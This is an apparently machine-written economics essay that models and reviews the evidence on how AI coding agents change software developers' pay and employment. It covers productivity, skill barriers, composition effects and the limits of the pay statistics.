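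*AI's quality / the worker's original quality > ((m − k)/m)^((m − k)/k)*

For a job with five equal tasks, of which AI takes over one, the right-hand side is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 0.41. Output therefore rises if AI does that task more than 41% as well as the worker did, because each of the other four tasks gets 25% more time. This assumes that the extra time improves the other work, which seems plausible for code review but less so for waiting for a client's approval. Whether the higher output raises pay across the occupation again depends on demand.

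In the same model, adopting AI is costly for a firm and automating a job's last remaining task saves a whole salary, so Imas expects firms to invest most in automating jobs with few tasks left for people to do. A developer who only turns specifications into code is therefore in a weaker position than one who also talks to users and decides what to build.

People can also gain from tasks that AI creates. In the standard models that Autor and Thompson review, new tasks for people always raise demand for labour. Agents have already created some, such as writing specifications precise enough for an agent to follow. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, this takes 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature. That offsets part of the time saved on coding, which reduces the productivity gain but also means that developers lose fewer hours of work.

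### What an employer can keep

In the small model, developers can easily move to another employer. If they can't, the firm keeps part of the gain. Suppose a firm employs 100 developers at $160,000 each and has to raise everyone's pay by 1% to attract four more. The four recruits' salaries would come to about $646,000 and the raises for existing staff to $160,000, so each recruit would cost the firm just over $200,000. If a developer adds $200,000 in revenue, the firm won't hire the four and will keep paying $160,000.

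A firm with wage-setting power pays a share *h/(1 + h)* of the revenue its last worker adds, where *h* is the elasticity of labour supply to that one firm. This elasticity differs from *n*, which describes how many people join the whole occupation when pay rises everywhere. Here *h* is 4, so the share is 80%. If AI raises the revenue from each developer by 20%, to $240,000, and *h* doesn't change, pay also rises by 20%, to $192,000, and the firm keeps a fifth of the gain. Wage-setting power makes pay grow more slowly than revenue only if AI makes it harder for developers to leave. If *h* drops to 2 because rivals have fewer openings, the share falls to 67%, pay stays at $160,000, and the firm keeps the entire gain.

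Developers may have fewer job openings. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that large firms hired fewer technical workers after adopting Copilot, although they didn't lose or dismiss more of their existing ones. When there are fewer openings, even developers who keep their jobs may have less bargaining power.

H-1B visas, which the United States gives to skilled workers, tie immigrants to the employer that sponsored them, as Bound and colleagues describe, so these workers have particularly few alternatives. There is modest evidence that competition between employers still affects their pay. Using data from 2010 to 2019, Raux showed in *Recruitment Competition and Labor Demand for High-Skilled Foreign Workers* that when start-ups advertised more jobs in an area, employers there offered 3% more in their applications for H-1B workers. This happened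 only in computer-related occupations. The finding doesn't prove that employers have wage-setting power, since pay would also rise with demand in a fully competitive market.

### One developer's gain and everyone's

A developer who gets an effective AI tool before anyone else can earn much more than the formula predicts. One person's extra output is too small to affect the price of software, so 50% more output brings in 50% more revenue. A freelancer who charges by the project receives the extra revenue directly, and an employee can bargain for some of it if other employers can see the extra output. But as other developers adopt the tool, the price falls and the advantage disappears. The table shows pay relative to its level before AI in the earlier example, with *n* = 1 and a 50% productivity gain for anyone who uses the tool.

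| | Elasticity of demand 1.5 | Elasticity of demand 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer to use AI | +50% | +50% |
| A developer with AI, once nearly everyone has it | +8% | −7% |
| A developer without AI, once nearly everyone has it | −28% | −38% |

Individual developers therefore have good reason to adopt AI even when its spread lowers pay for all of them. With inelastic demand, a developer who uses the tool earns 7% less than before, while one who refuses it earns 38% less.

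Comparing the pay of AI users and non-users is also misleading. In both columns, a developer with AI earns 50% more than one without it at every stage, so a survey comparing the two groups would find the same premium whether AI had raised or lowered the occupation's pay.

Demand is also more elastic for one firm than for the whole industry, because customers switch between suppliers much more readily than they increase their total spending on software. Raymond and Dillon list three ways in which AI changes a firm's demand for labour: the firm may produce more software, divide tasks differently among its staff, and need fewer hours for the tasks it already does. When an early adopter produces more, some of its new customers may come from competitors, and Raymond and Dillon warn that results for individual firms can therefore look better than the effect on the market. An early adopter can hire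 more developers and pay them better while its competitors cut more jobs than it creates.

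## When does a lower skill barrier reduce developers' pay?

The wage formula so far assumes that AI doesn't change who can work as a developer. If AI also lowers the skill barrier, developers can earn less even when customers buy far more software. Whether they do depends on which tasks AI takes over and how many people those tasks used to keep out of the profession.

### Autor and Thompson's model

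Autor and Thompson rank tasks on a single scale of expertise and assume that a worker can do every task up to their own level and none above it. Each occupation combines tasks from different levels, and everyone in it must do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task sets the skill barrier, so someone who can do only 95% of the job can't hold it.

Suppose a job has three tasks: answering users' emails, which anyone can do; writing code, which takes two years to learn; and designing systems, which takes eight. If AI takes over the coding, newcomers still need eight years of training. Developers who already have that training can spend more time on design and produce more, so their pay rises if demand is elastic. If AI takes over design instead, newcomers need only two years of training, so more people enter and pay falls, though the newcomers may still earn more than they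 did before.

In the formal model, machines take over tasks from easiest to hardest. An occupation's pay rises until machines reach its last expert task, then drops immediately to the pay of unskilled work, while employment jumps. Real occupations would change more gradually, and AI may not take over tasks in that order. Even so, the model shows that pay can fall after rising for several years.

In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson uses taxi driving as an example of a lowered barrier. Drivers once needed to know a city's streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which led to many more drivers and lower pay.

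### The test on 303 occupations

To test the model on American jobs between 1980 and 2018, Autor and Thompson measured expertise without relying on pay or education, using the words in official descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Specialists coin words for things that other people seldom discuss, so a task described in rare, specialized words probably needs expertise. "Elasticity", which is uncommon and nearly always appears in economics, is stronger evidence of expertise than "pernicious", which is also uncommon but appears in writing on many subjects. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

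The researchers then compared the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018, using a language model to match tasks by meaning because the wording had changed. File clerks, for example, had stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers.

For each increase of a tenth of a standard deviation in an occupation's expertise, pay grew about 1.8% more than in comparable occupations, and employment grew about 5% less. The gap between proofreaders and electricians is about 1.3 standard deviations. Where expertise fell, pay did worse and employment did better. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs, as they would if demand for their work had risen.

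These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at routine tasks, which computers were taking over everywhere. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Pay fell where those tasks had been the expert part of the job and rose where they had been the supporting part. The result for employment became statistically significant only after they excluded four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators.

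The test has two weaknesses when applied to developers. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that their measure underrates technical work described in ordinary words such as "analyze", "test" and "develop", which are common in developers' job descriptions. They also couldn't clearly separate changes in existing workers' pay from changes in who does the job, such as less experienced people entering it because it has become easier.

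### Two kinds of clerk

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over, yet their jobs changed in opposite ways.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
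| Inventory clerks: real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Software took over accounting clerks' arithmetic and filing, leaving them with the discrepancies and other problems that take training to resolve. It also took over inventory clerks' tracking and price calculations, which had been the hard part of their work, and left them to count stock and fill shelves.

Autor and Thompson give another possible reason for the fall in accounting clerks' employment: firms may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. But saturated demand alone should have lowered pay too, so this explanation fits the figures only if something else raised average pay, such as firms cutting their lowest-paid clerks first. The inventory clerks are better evidence for the model. Online retail must have created many of their new jobs, but higher demand alone would have raised their pay. Their pay fell despite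 the rapid hiring, which suggests that the work had become easier to enter.

The measured changes in expertise are probably too small to explain most of the difference between the clerks. Expertise rose by only about 0.12 standard deviations across all clerical work over the period, which corresponds to a pay rise of about 2%. Unless accounting clerks were very unusual, either most of their 39% pay rise had other causes or the word-based measure misses much of what changed.

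### Is writing code the expert task?

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson apply their model to software. They treat routine code and debugging as supporting work for senior engineers. AI leaves seniors more time for design and difficult problems, so their pay should rise. For juniors, writing working code is the expert task and the main thing they had to offer. The model predicts lower entry-level pay and possibly more jobs, as people enter the field who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

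Some evidence supports their view of senior work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers valued agents for productivity but kept control of design and implementation, and used their expertise to direct the agents and judge which tasks to give them. This describes how experienced developers choose to work, so it doesn't prove that an inexperienced person would fail. Agents have also improved a lot since 2025.

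A stronger argument for treating code as supporting work is that someone has to decide whether the agent's output is right. Malo and colleagues cite METR's estimates that a model released in April 2026 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about 17 hours, and an 80% success rate on tasks that take about 3 hours. Later models are stronger, but as long as agents sometimes fail, their output is worth much more to someone who can spot the failures. If spotting them takes the same knowledge as writing the code, automating the writing hardly lowers the skill barrier.

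On a software team, however, someone other than the person producing the code can supply that knowledge. In the model, each worker must do every remaining task, but software teams already split the work, with one person proposing a change and another reviewing it. A newcomer with an agent can therefore do a junior's job if a senior checks the result. This lowers the barrier only for juniors, and it makes seniors' time more valuable because every newcomer needs some of it.

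The answer also depends on the type of software. For a small firm's booking page or a script that merges spreadsheets, writing the code was usually the only hard part, and the customer can see whether the result works. A payment system, however, can work in a demonstration and then charge some customers twice when the network fails. Developers who build such systems are paid largely for anticipating such failures, so automating the writing of code replaces little of their expertise.

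For some software, the scarce knowledge is in a field outside computing. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and caught a calculation that was physically invalid although it had passed its numerical tests. A professional programmer who didn't know physics might well have missed it. When agents write the code, a physicist or an accountant may become a better candidate for this kind of work than a developer who knows neither field.

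Computer programmers, who turn other people's designs into code, don't fit the model well. Coding is clearly their expert task, so the model predicts that automating it would bring in newcomers and raise employment. Yet the number of US programmers fell by 16% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*. Part of that fall continues an old decline, and part is due to relabelling. A lower barrier can bring people into an occupation only if there is still work for them, and a job that consists almost entirely of coding may have little left once an agent does the coding. Telephone operators disappeared in the same way. The model excludes such cases because it assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that only people can do.

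### Who is coming in

Many people who aren't developers now make software. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* collects figures from companies whose tools build programs from plain-language descriptions. Vercel classes 63% of the users of such tools as non-developers. Lovable says that 60% of its own users are non-developers, and that its users start more than 100,000 projects a day. The companies have an interest in reporting large numbers, and Lovable's project count doesn't show how many projects are finished.

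Developers' own tools are also spreading to other occupations. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers outside software made up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. But they mainly used it for work such as reports and spreadsheets, which was never a developer's job. OpenAI reports that its own staff in non-technical roles regularly use Codex for coding, debugging and automation. Few employers resemble OpenAI, though. Its staff know the models well, have plenty of training and can use them at very little cost, as Virtualization Review (2026) notes.

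Most of these people are not competing for developers' jobs. A marketing manager who builds a dashboard is still counted and paid as a marketing manager. The dashboard can still reduce developers' pay if it replaces one the company would have bought or commissioned, but often it replaces nothing. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of developers, which Malo and colleagues analyse, 77% of respondents who build software for their own organization's use made small scripts and 63% made internal tools for their team. Only 19% said they were replacing a paid supplier.

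New developers in lower-paid countries could compete more directly, since American firms can hire them remotely or through contractors. About 36 million people joined GitHub in 2025, including about 5.2 million in India, according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026). IANS's *India’s developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026) reported that more than two million people in India joined between the start of 2026 and April 11, a pace roughly 40% faster than in 2025. Malo and colleagues found that GitHub's total grew by 13.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. But India's share of new accounts was about one in seven in both 2025 and early 2026, so growth has sped up worldwide rather than shifted towards India.

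An account is a poor measure of skill, since it may belong to a student or to someone who signed up once and never came back. None of these figures shows how many of the new users could do the work of an American developer who earns $136,000. The number of people who can produce some software has clearly grown very fast. Nobody seems to have measured how many people employers would hire as developers, but that number has probably grown much less.

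### What still keeps people out

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the level of expertise a job requires can depend on licensing as well as technology. A nurse with an excellent diagnostic tool still can't legally do everything a doctor may do. Most software developers need no licence, so if AI made the work easy enough, the law wouldn't stop newcomers from doing it.

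Security is a bigger obstacle, because a program can do everything its maker wants and still expose its users' data. According to *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, the security company Veracode found in 2025 that 45% of AI-generated code failed basic security tests, and a separate audit found critical flaws exposing user data in 10% of apps built by describing them to an AI. Newer models may write safer code, but people who don't know what to look for can't tell whether they do. In March 2026 Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, still described making coding agents safe for non-technical users as a goal the company had not yet achieved (Fortune, 2026).

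Building a first version is also much easier than finishing a product. Malo and colleagues examined the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to reproduce twelve well-known programs, including Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Its contributors and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in twelve days, but the median application was only 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps. The remaining work includes adding missing features and fixing faults that appear only in use, and finding those faults takes skilled people.

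A firm that builds its own software is also responsible for keeping it working. Malo and colleagues compare the cost of buying software with the cost of building it, which includes checking, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. A firm that builds its own payroll system, for example, has to fix it when it pays people the wrong amount. This responsibility hardly matters for a tool that three colleagues use, but for payroll it is a good reason to employ someone who understands the code, even if that person wrote none of it.

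How long these obstacles last depends partly on how companies design the tools. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) warns that research focused on autonomous performance could produce ever more capable agents "that fewer people know how to wield". That would raise the skill barrier and help the developers who can use them. The paper also calls for ways for non-experts to check code. If these worked well, they would remove much of the remaining barrier and much of the premium that experienced developers earn for reviewing code.

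### How many newcomers it takes

The small model of pay needs only one more term to include newcomers. Let *ΔS* be the log increase in the number of people who are able and willing to work as developers at current pay. The number of developers then changes by *ΔS + n × Δw* instead of *n × Δw* alone. Setting purchases equal to output as before gives

*Δw = [(e − 1) × ΔA − ΔS] / (e + n)*

Suppose again that AI raises output per developer by 50%, with *e* = 1.5 and *n* = 1. Without newcomers, pay rises by 8%. The productivity term is 0.5 × 0.405, or 0.203, so pay rises only if *ΔS* is below 0.203, meaning that the number of qualified people grows by less than about 22%. If it grows by 30%, pay falls by about 2%, even though employment rises by 27% and customers buy 90% more software at a 35% lower price.

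The table gives the change in pay for other values, still with a 50% productivity gain and *n* = 1.

| Elasticity of demand | No newcomers | Pool grows 10% | Pool grows 30% | Pool doubles | Growth at which pay is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +4% | −1% | −8% | −24% | 8% |
| 1.5 | +8% | +4% | −2% | −18% | 22% |
| 3 | +22% | +20% | +15% | +3% | 125% |

The break-even point doesn't depend on *n* but is very sensitive to the elasticity of demand, which economists haven't measured well. At an elasticity of 1.2, an 8% larger pool is enough to cancel the whole gain. If demand is inelastic, newcomers make the fall in pay worse.

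In the United States, 22% of the software developers in the employer survey is about 380,000 people. Millions of people now make software with AI, but in a comparison with that figure, only those who could do a developer's whole job count in full. A newcomer who produces a quarter as much as a typical developer with the same tools counts as roughly a quarter of a developer.

People who build their own tools buy less software but don't add to the number of developers. If they replaced about 18% of the software that customers would otherwise have bought, pay would fall by as much as it would with a 22% larger pool of developers, again cancelling the gain from higher productivity. Employment would stay the same, though, instead of rising by 22% as it would with newcomers.

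The formula's least realistic assumption here is that all developers are interchangeable. If AI doubles the number of people who can do junior work but adds nobody who can do senior work, applying the formula to each group separately gives a rough estimate. With the same 50% gain and an elasticity of 1.5, juniors' pay falls by 18% and seniors' rises by 8%. The real gap is probably larger, since newcomers need seniors to review their work.

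### Crowding in Beijing

The closest thing to a direct test of crowding is *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), in which He, Zhao and colleagues analysed nearly 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They scored each neighbourhood by how exposed its jobs were to generative AI in 2018, then used difference-in-differences to compare posted wages before and after the release of ChatGPT. In a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed, pay fell by about 14% relative to others. The share of high-skill jobs in highly exposed areas grew over the same years. They conclude that AI made skilled tasks easier while educated workers kept crowding into the same districts.

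The pattern fits a falling skill barrier, but the evidence for it is weak. Job advertisements record what employers ask for, not how many people apply, so they can't show crowding directly. The data also cover all kinds of work, not just software. Pay in the most exposed areas had been falling since 2021, when the government was tightening its control of technology companies, and although He and colleagues adjust for this, its effect is hard to remove completely. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China at the time, and a relative fall of 17.5% in 2023 alone seems too large and too early for AI to be the main cause. By 2024 the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

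### Where future seniors come from

A lower barrier for juniors could eventually make senior developers scarcer. Juniors learn by working under experts, and fewer will get that chance if AI does the work that used to justify hiring them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that a technology that replaces entry-level work while helping experts can in this way reduce the future supply of the expertise it depends on. This would make *ΔS* for seniors negative in the formula. If the number of seniors willing to work at any given rate of pay fell by 10%, the same 50% productivity gain would raise their pay by 13% instead of 8%.

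Any shortage of senior developers might not last. Autor and Thompson point out that medicine and aviation already train novices through residencies and flight simulators, and they expect similar arrangements to appear elsewhere if experience becomes valuable enough. But someone would have to pay for the training, and a firm that trains a junior for five years can lose that developer to a competitor. A shortage would take most of a decade to develop, and by then agents may be doing much of the design and review that makes seniors valuable now.

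## What would pay and employment data look like if one mechanism dominated?

Higher productivity changes how many developers firms want to employ, while a lower skill barrier changes how many people can do the work, so each produces a different combination of changes in pay and employment. The examples in the table come from the model of pay, with a labour supply elasticity of 1. The two productivity cases assume 50% more output per developer, and the two skill-barrier cases assume unchanged productivity and a demand elasticity of 1.5.

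| What AI does | Example | Pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises productivity, with elastic demand | Elasticity of demand 1.5 | Up (+8%) | Up (+8%) |
| Raises productivity, with inelastic demand | Elasticity of demand 0.7 | Down (−7%) | Down (−7%) |
| Lowers the skill barrier | 20% more people can do the job | Down (−7%) | Up (+12%) |
| Raises the skill barrier | One-sixth fewer people can do the job | Up (+8%) | Down (−10%) |

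An 8% pay rise could occur because customers are buying far more software or because fewer people can make it. Job counts distinguish the two cases, because firms add developers in the first and lose them in the second.

Both mechanisms are probably at work together, which makes the evidence harder to read. When newcomers exactly cancel the gain from higher productivity, someone who looked only at pay would conclude that AI had done nothing. In the model, the two effects can be separated with the changes in pay (*Δw*) and jobs (*ΔL*), both in logs:

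*change in the number of qualified people = ΔL − n × Δw*

*shift in demand for developers = ΔL + e × Δw*

Suppose pay falls by 2% and jobs rise by 27%. If *n* is 1, the pool of qualified people has grown by about 30%. Economists don't know *n* precisely, but any value between 0.2 and 4 gives growth of between 28% and 38%, so we can safely conclude that the pool has grown a lot. The shift in demand is harder to interpret because firms may want more or fewer developers for reasons other than AI. A recession lowers both pay and jobs, just as higher productivity does when demand is inelastic. Data on software output would distinguish the two, because developers produce 40% more software in the inelastic example, even though there are fewer of them, but produce less in an ordinary recession.

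### How averages mislead

Suppose a company employs 30 junior developers at $90,000 and 70 senior ones at $170,000, so mean pay is $146,000. It then halves the number of juniors by not replacing those who leave. Mean pay rises 7%, to about $156,000, although nobody's pay has changed, and the number of developers falls 15%. Anyone comparing the 7% rise and the 15% fall with the table would wrongly conclude that AI had raised the skill barrier.

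This composition effect can hide a pay cut. If the company also cut everyone's salary by 5%, the mean would still be 1% higher than at the start. The effect can also make pay appear to fall even if no one's salary is cut. If the company hired 30 more juniors at $90,000 instead of losing 15, the mean would fall by 9%.

The mix of workers does seem to be changing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. It estimates that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations, those with many tasks that AI can do, is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. If the company in the example lost 19% of its juniors, its mean pay would rise by a little over 2%. That is small next to the 7% in the example,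 but large enough to matter when annual raises are about 3%.

Looking at juniors and seniors separately only partly accounts for changes in the mix of workers, because the mix also changes within each group. Raymond and Dillon found that firms whose purchasing schedules led them to consider Copilot earlier began to hire experienced software engineers with about 1.3 more years since their first degree. This shift in hiring could by itself raise average senior pay.

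One remedy is to hold the mix fixed. If the weights stay at 30% and 70%, the company's average stays at $146,000 however many juniors it loses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) also uses fixed employment weights, but it covers broad groups of occupations and has no separate figure for software developers.

### What the pay statistics miss

The OEWS employer survey, the obvious source for developers' pay, is poorly suited to detecting a recent change. Each estimate combines six half-yearly rounds of responses, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*, so the oldest round in the May 2025 estimates dates from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The Bureau updates older wages by assuming that pay in each occupation changed at the same rate as pay in a broader group of occupations. If developers'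 pay had dropped by 6% relative to that group in the summer of 2024, only two of the six rounds would have captured the drop, and the May 2025 estimates would have shown a fall of roughly 2%. The full 6% wouldn't appear until the May 2027 estimates.

Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult because the Bureau introduced a new estimation method in 2021 and, until 2022, sorted most private employers' wages into twelve bands. According to the Bureau's handbook chapter *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, the top band began at $208,000 in the rounds from November 2017 to May 2019, so raises for the best-paid developers would hardly have shown in the survey.

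The Bureau doesn't encourage using the survey to study changes over time. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* argues in its appendix that minor modifications make this possible, although about 20% of employers don't respond and the Bureau has to estimate their figures. Comparisons over several years from 2022 onwards seem reasonable, but a change from one year to the next is weak evidence. The survey also doesn't record age, so it can't show whether a change in average pay came from a change in the mix of junior and senior staff.

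The survey excludes company shares and profit-sharing, according to the Bureau's archived *OES Pay Terms*. This is a bigger problem for the best-paid developers. A developer who earns a $150,000 salary and $100,000 a year in shares loses 20% of total pay if the employer halves the share grant, but the survey would record no change. It would also miss the gain if the company's share price doubled.

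Posted wages are more current, but they cover only jobs that employers are trying to fill. Waldron's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* found that real advertised pay in the state's AI-exposed occupations had risen by 16% since 2022, compared with 11% in others. Waldron suggests that AI may be making these workers more valuable. But advertisements for exposed jobs also fell further, by 41% compared with 35%. If employers mostly stopped advertising junior jobs, average posted pay would rise even if no job paid more.

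Some salary datasets contain estimates rather than actual salaries. Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online profiles, estimates each person's pay from details such as job title, seniority, employer and location. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* and acknowledge that they couldn't check them against what people earned. If employers start paying less for the same job title, the estimates may not change until Revelio updates its model with new wage data.

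### Why hiring changes before pay

Firms can stop hiring within weeks, but they seldom cut the salaries of people they already employ. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found that employers had mainly changed how many people they employed, and had changed pay little. Unchanged salaries in the first few years are therefore weak evidence that AI has not affected developers' market value.

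The people most affected may not appear in developer pay data. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people are taking longer to find jobs, while they aren't leaving or losing jobs any faster. A developer who spends a year looking for work and then takes a lower-paid job in another occupation has lost a lot of income, but average developer pay doesn't reflect that loss.

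Employers can also reduce real pay by keeping raises below inflation. In the year to September 2026, wages and salaries in US private industry rose 3.1% but fell 0.6% after inflation, according to the Employment Cost Index. Real pay cuts made this way take several years to become large.

### Other explanations for the slump

Software hiring fell sharply after 2022, and AI was only one of several things that changed. Critics of the payroll research have offered explanations including interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies and distortions from remote work (Fortune, 2026). Changes in tax law and the movement of jobs abroad could also have contributed. A suitable comparison can separate the effect of each from that of AI.

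| Possible cause | A comparison that would help to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Pandemic hiring boom | Firms that hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, and similar firms that didn't |
| Interest rates | Similar jobs at firms that depend on borrowing or new investment, and at firms that don't |
| Tax treatment of research | Developers and other AI-exposed workers, before and after each change in the law |
| Offshoring | The same firms' hiring at home and abroad |

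The timing of the fall in job postings supports the idea that the pandemic boom mattered. An index of postings for software developers fell from 233.9 in February 2022 to 142.5 when ChatGPT appeared, and to 78.3 in 2026. Malo and colleagues point out that most of the fall came before ChatGPT, which is true in index points, but the percentage fall was larger after the release (45%) than before it (39%). The end of the boom is a good explanation for the earlier fall but a less complete one for the later fall.

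The tax change came at about the same time. From 2022, US companies had to spread their deductions for research spending, including software development, over five years, or over fifteen for work done abroad. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent it all on American developers could deduct only a tenth of that in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 even though it had made no profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025. If the tax rule was a major cause of the slump, hiring should have recovered most at the firms that had paid the most extra tax. The rule can't explain much of what happened in other occupations. Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment began to rise in early 2022 in office administration and business operations as well as in computing.

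Interest rates are the most disputed explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues estimated a large increase in unemployment risk after the release in occupations more exposed to AI. The increase was no longer statistically significant when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. They also found that young people's employment had fallen further in the most exposed jobs than in the average job, both in occupations that are sensitive to rates and in those that aren't.

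Neither test is decisive. Interest rates rose sharply only once in Frank and colleagues' study period, at about the time AI was spreading, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. Their unemployment figures also come from insurance claims, which miss many new graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure of interest-rate sensitivity groups occupations coarsely and doesn't distinguish young workers from old. But the two teams agree more than their papers' titles suggest. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline among young workers becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall.

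Raymond and Dillon avoid much of this problem by comparing firms that faced the same interest rates and tax rules. All the firms already stored code on GitHub, and each had a regular date for reviewing its contract. GitHub and its customers had set these dates before Copilot existed. Firms found it easier to buy Copilot during a review, so an early date led to earlier adoption for reasons unrelated to the firm's hiring plans. If a general hiring freeze had coincided with the reviews, firms should also have hired fewer accountants, but they didn't. Hiring also didn't shift towards India, as it would have if offshoring explained the results.

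In Raymond and Dillon's data, hiring also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot, from an average monthly rate of 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. They attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to a general contraction in these occupations. A study that attributed the whole fall to AI would therefore overstate AI's effect at least twofold.

### What a null result rules out

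Many studies find no statistically significant effect of AI on jobs or pay. How much we can learn from this depends on the width of the confidence interval. Suppose a study estimates that AI changed developers' pay by −1%, with an interval from −5% to +3%. That interval excludes both the 7% fall and the 8% rise in the table of four cases, but it includes a 4% fall, which would cost a developer earning $136,000 more than $5,000 a year.

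Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, apply this reasoning to employment. American workers reported that generative AI saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours. Even if employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, employment across the economy would have fallen by only about 2%. In their version of one widely cited comparison, the data are consistent with employment falling by up to 0.39% for every 1% of working time that people spend using AI. Turning all the saved time into job cuts would reduce employment by 0.36% on the same scale, so the null result is too imprecise to rule this out. The calculation relies on strong assumptions, including that use of AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, and it concerns all occupations rather than developers specifically.

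Even if a study precisely estimated the effect on pay as zero, two large effects could be cancelling out. Difference-in-differences studies can also miss an effect shared by the two groups they compare. If AI lowered the pay of developers and of a comparison group of data analysts by 4% each, the estimated effect would be zero.

### The ideal dataset

The best data for this question would follow the same people's total pay, including bonuses and shares, for several years and record when each person's employer adopted AI tools. Following individuals removes the composition effect, because a junior's departure doesn't change anyone else's recorded pay. Developers' pay usually rises with experience anyway, so researchers would compare people at early-adopting firms with similar people at firms that adopted later. They would also have to track people who leave the occupation and graduates who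 never get a first job in it.

Parts of this dataset already exist. Raymond and Dillon have dated records of Copilot purchases linked to hiring and departures, but no pay data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have monthly payroll records for millions of workers, but they infer the influence of AI from people's occupations and don't observe when each employer adopted it. Danish research cited by Frank and colleagues comes closer by linking surveys of chatbot use to official earnings records. It found that users and non-users already earned different amounts before ChatGPT, a gap that researchers could have mistaken for an effect of AI without the earlier records.

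Linking payroll records to software purchases would show what happens to pay at firms that adopt AI, but it could miss the effect on the occupation as a whole. If adopters bid up developers' pay, other firms have to match it, so comparing the two groups shows little difference even though developers at both earn more. If adopters stop hiring, developers everywhere lose bargaining power, and the comparison would not capture that either. To measure these wider effects, researchers would have to compare whole labour markets, such as cities or countries, where firms adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to local demand for developers.

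## What has happened to software workers' pay since 2022?

The typical American software developer earned about $8,700 more in May 2025 than in May 2022, but prices rose slightly faster than that pay. Computer programmers' pay fell further behind prices, while the typical American worker's pay roughly kept up. The pay figures come from the OEWS employer survey. May 2022 is a useful starting point because it was a month before Copilot went on general sale and six months before ChatGPT was released.

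### The official record

Prices rose by a little over 7% from May 2022 to May 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) reported a further rise of 2.4% in the year to May 2025, which brings the three-year total to about 10%. A developer who earned the median of $127,260 in May 2022 would have needed about $140,000 in May 2025 to buy the same things. The actual median was $135,980, about 3% less.

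The table makes the same adjustment to other figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published for the two dates.

| | May 2022 | May 2025 | Nominal change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 10th percentile | $71,280 | $82,460 | +16% | +5% |
| Developers, median | $127,260 | $135,980 | +7% | −3% |
| Developers, 90th percentile | $198,100 | $214,670 | +8% | −1% |
| Developers, mean | $132,930 | $148,100 | +11% | +1% |
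| Programmers, median | $97,800 | $100,390 | +3% | −7% |
| Programmers, mean | $102,790 | $105,170 | +2% | −7% |
| All occupations, median | $46,300 | $50,980 | +10% | 0% |
| All occupations, mean | $61,900 | $69,770 | +13% | +2% |

Developers' real median pay fell by about 2.5% between 2022 and 2024, then by only 0.2% in the year to May 2025. If AI were the main cause, we might expect the larger fall to come later, since agents spread only in 2025. But the survey averages three years of responses, so we can learn little about the effect of agents from the figures so far.

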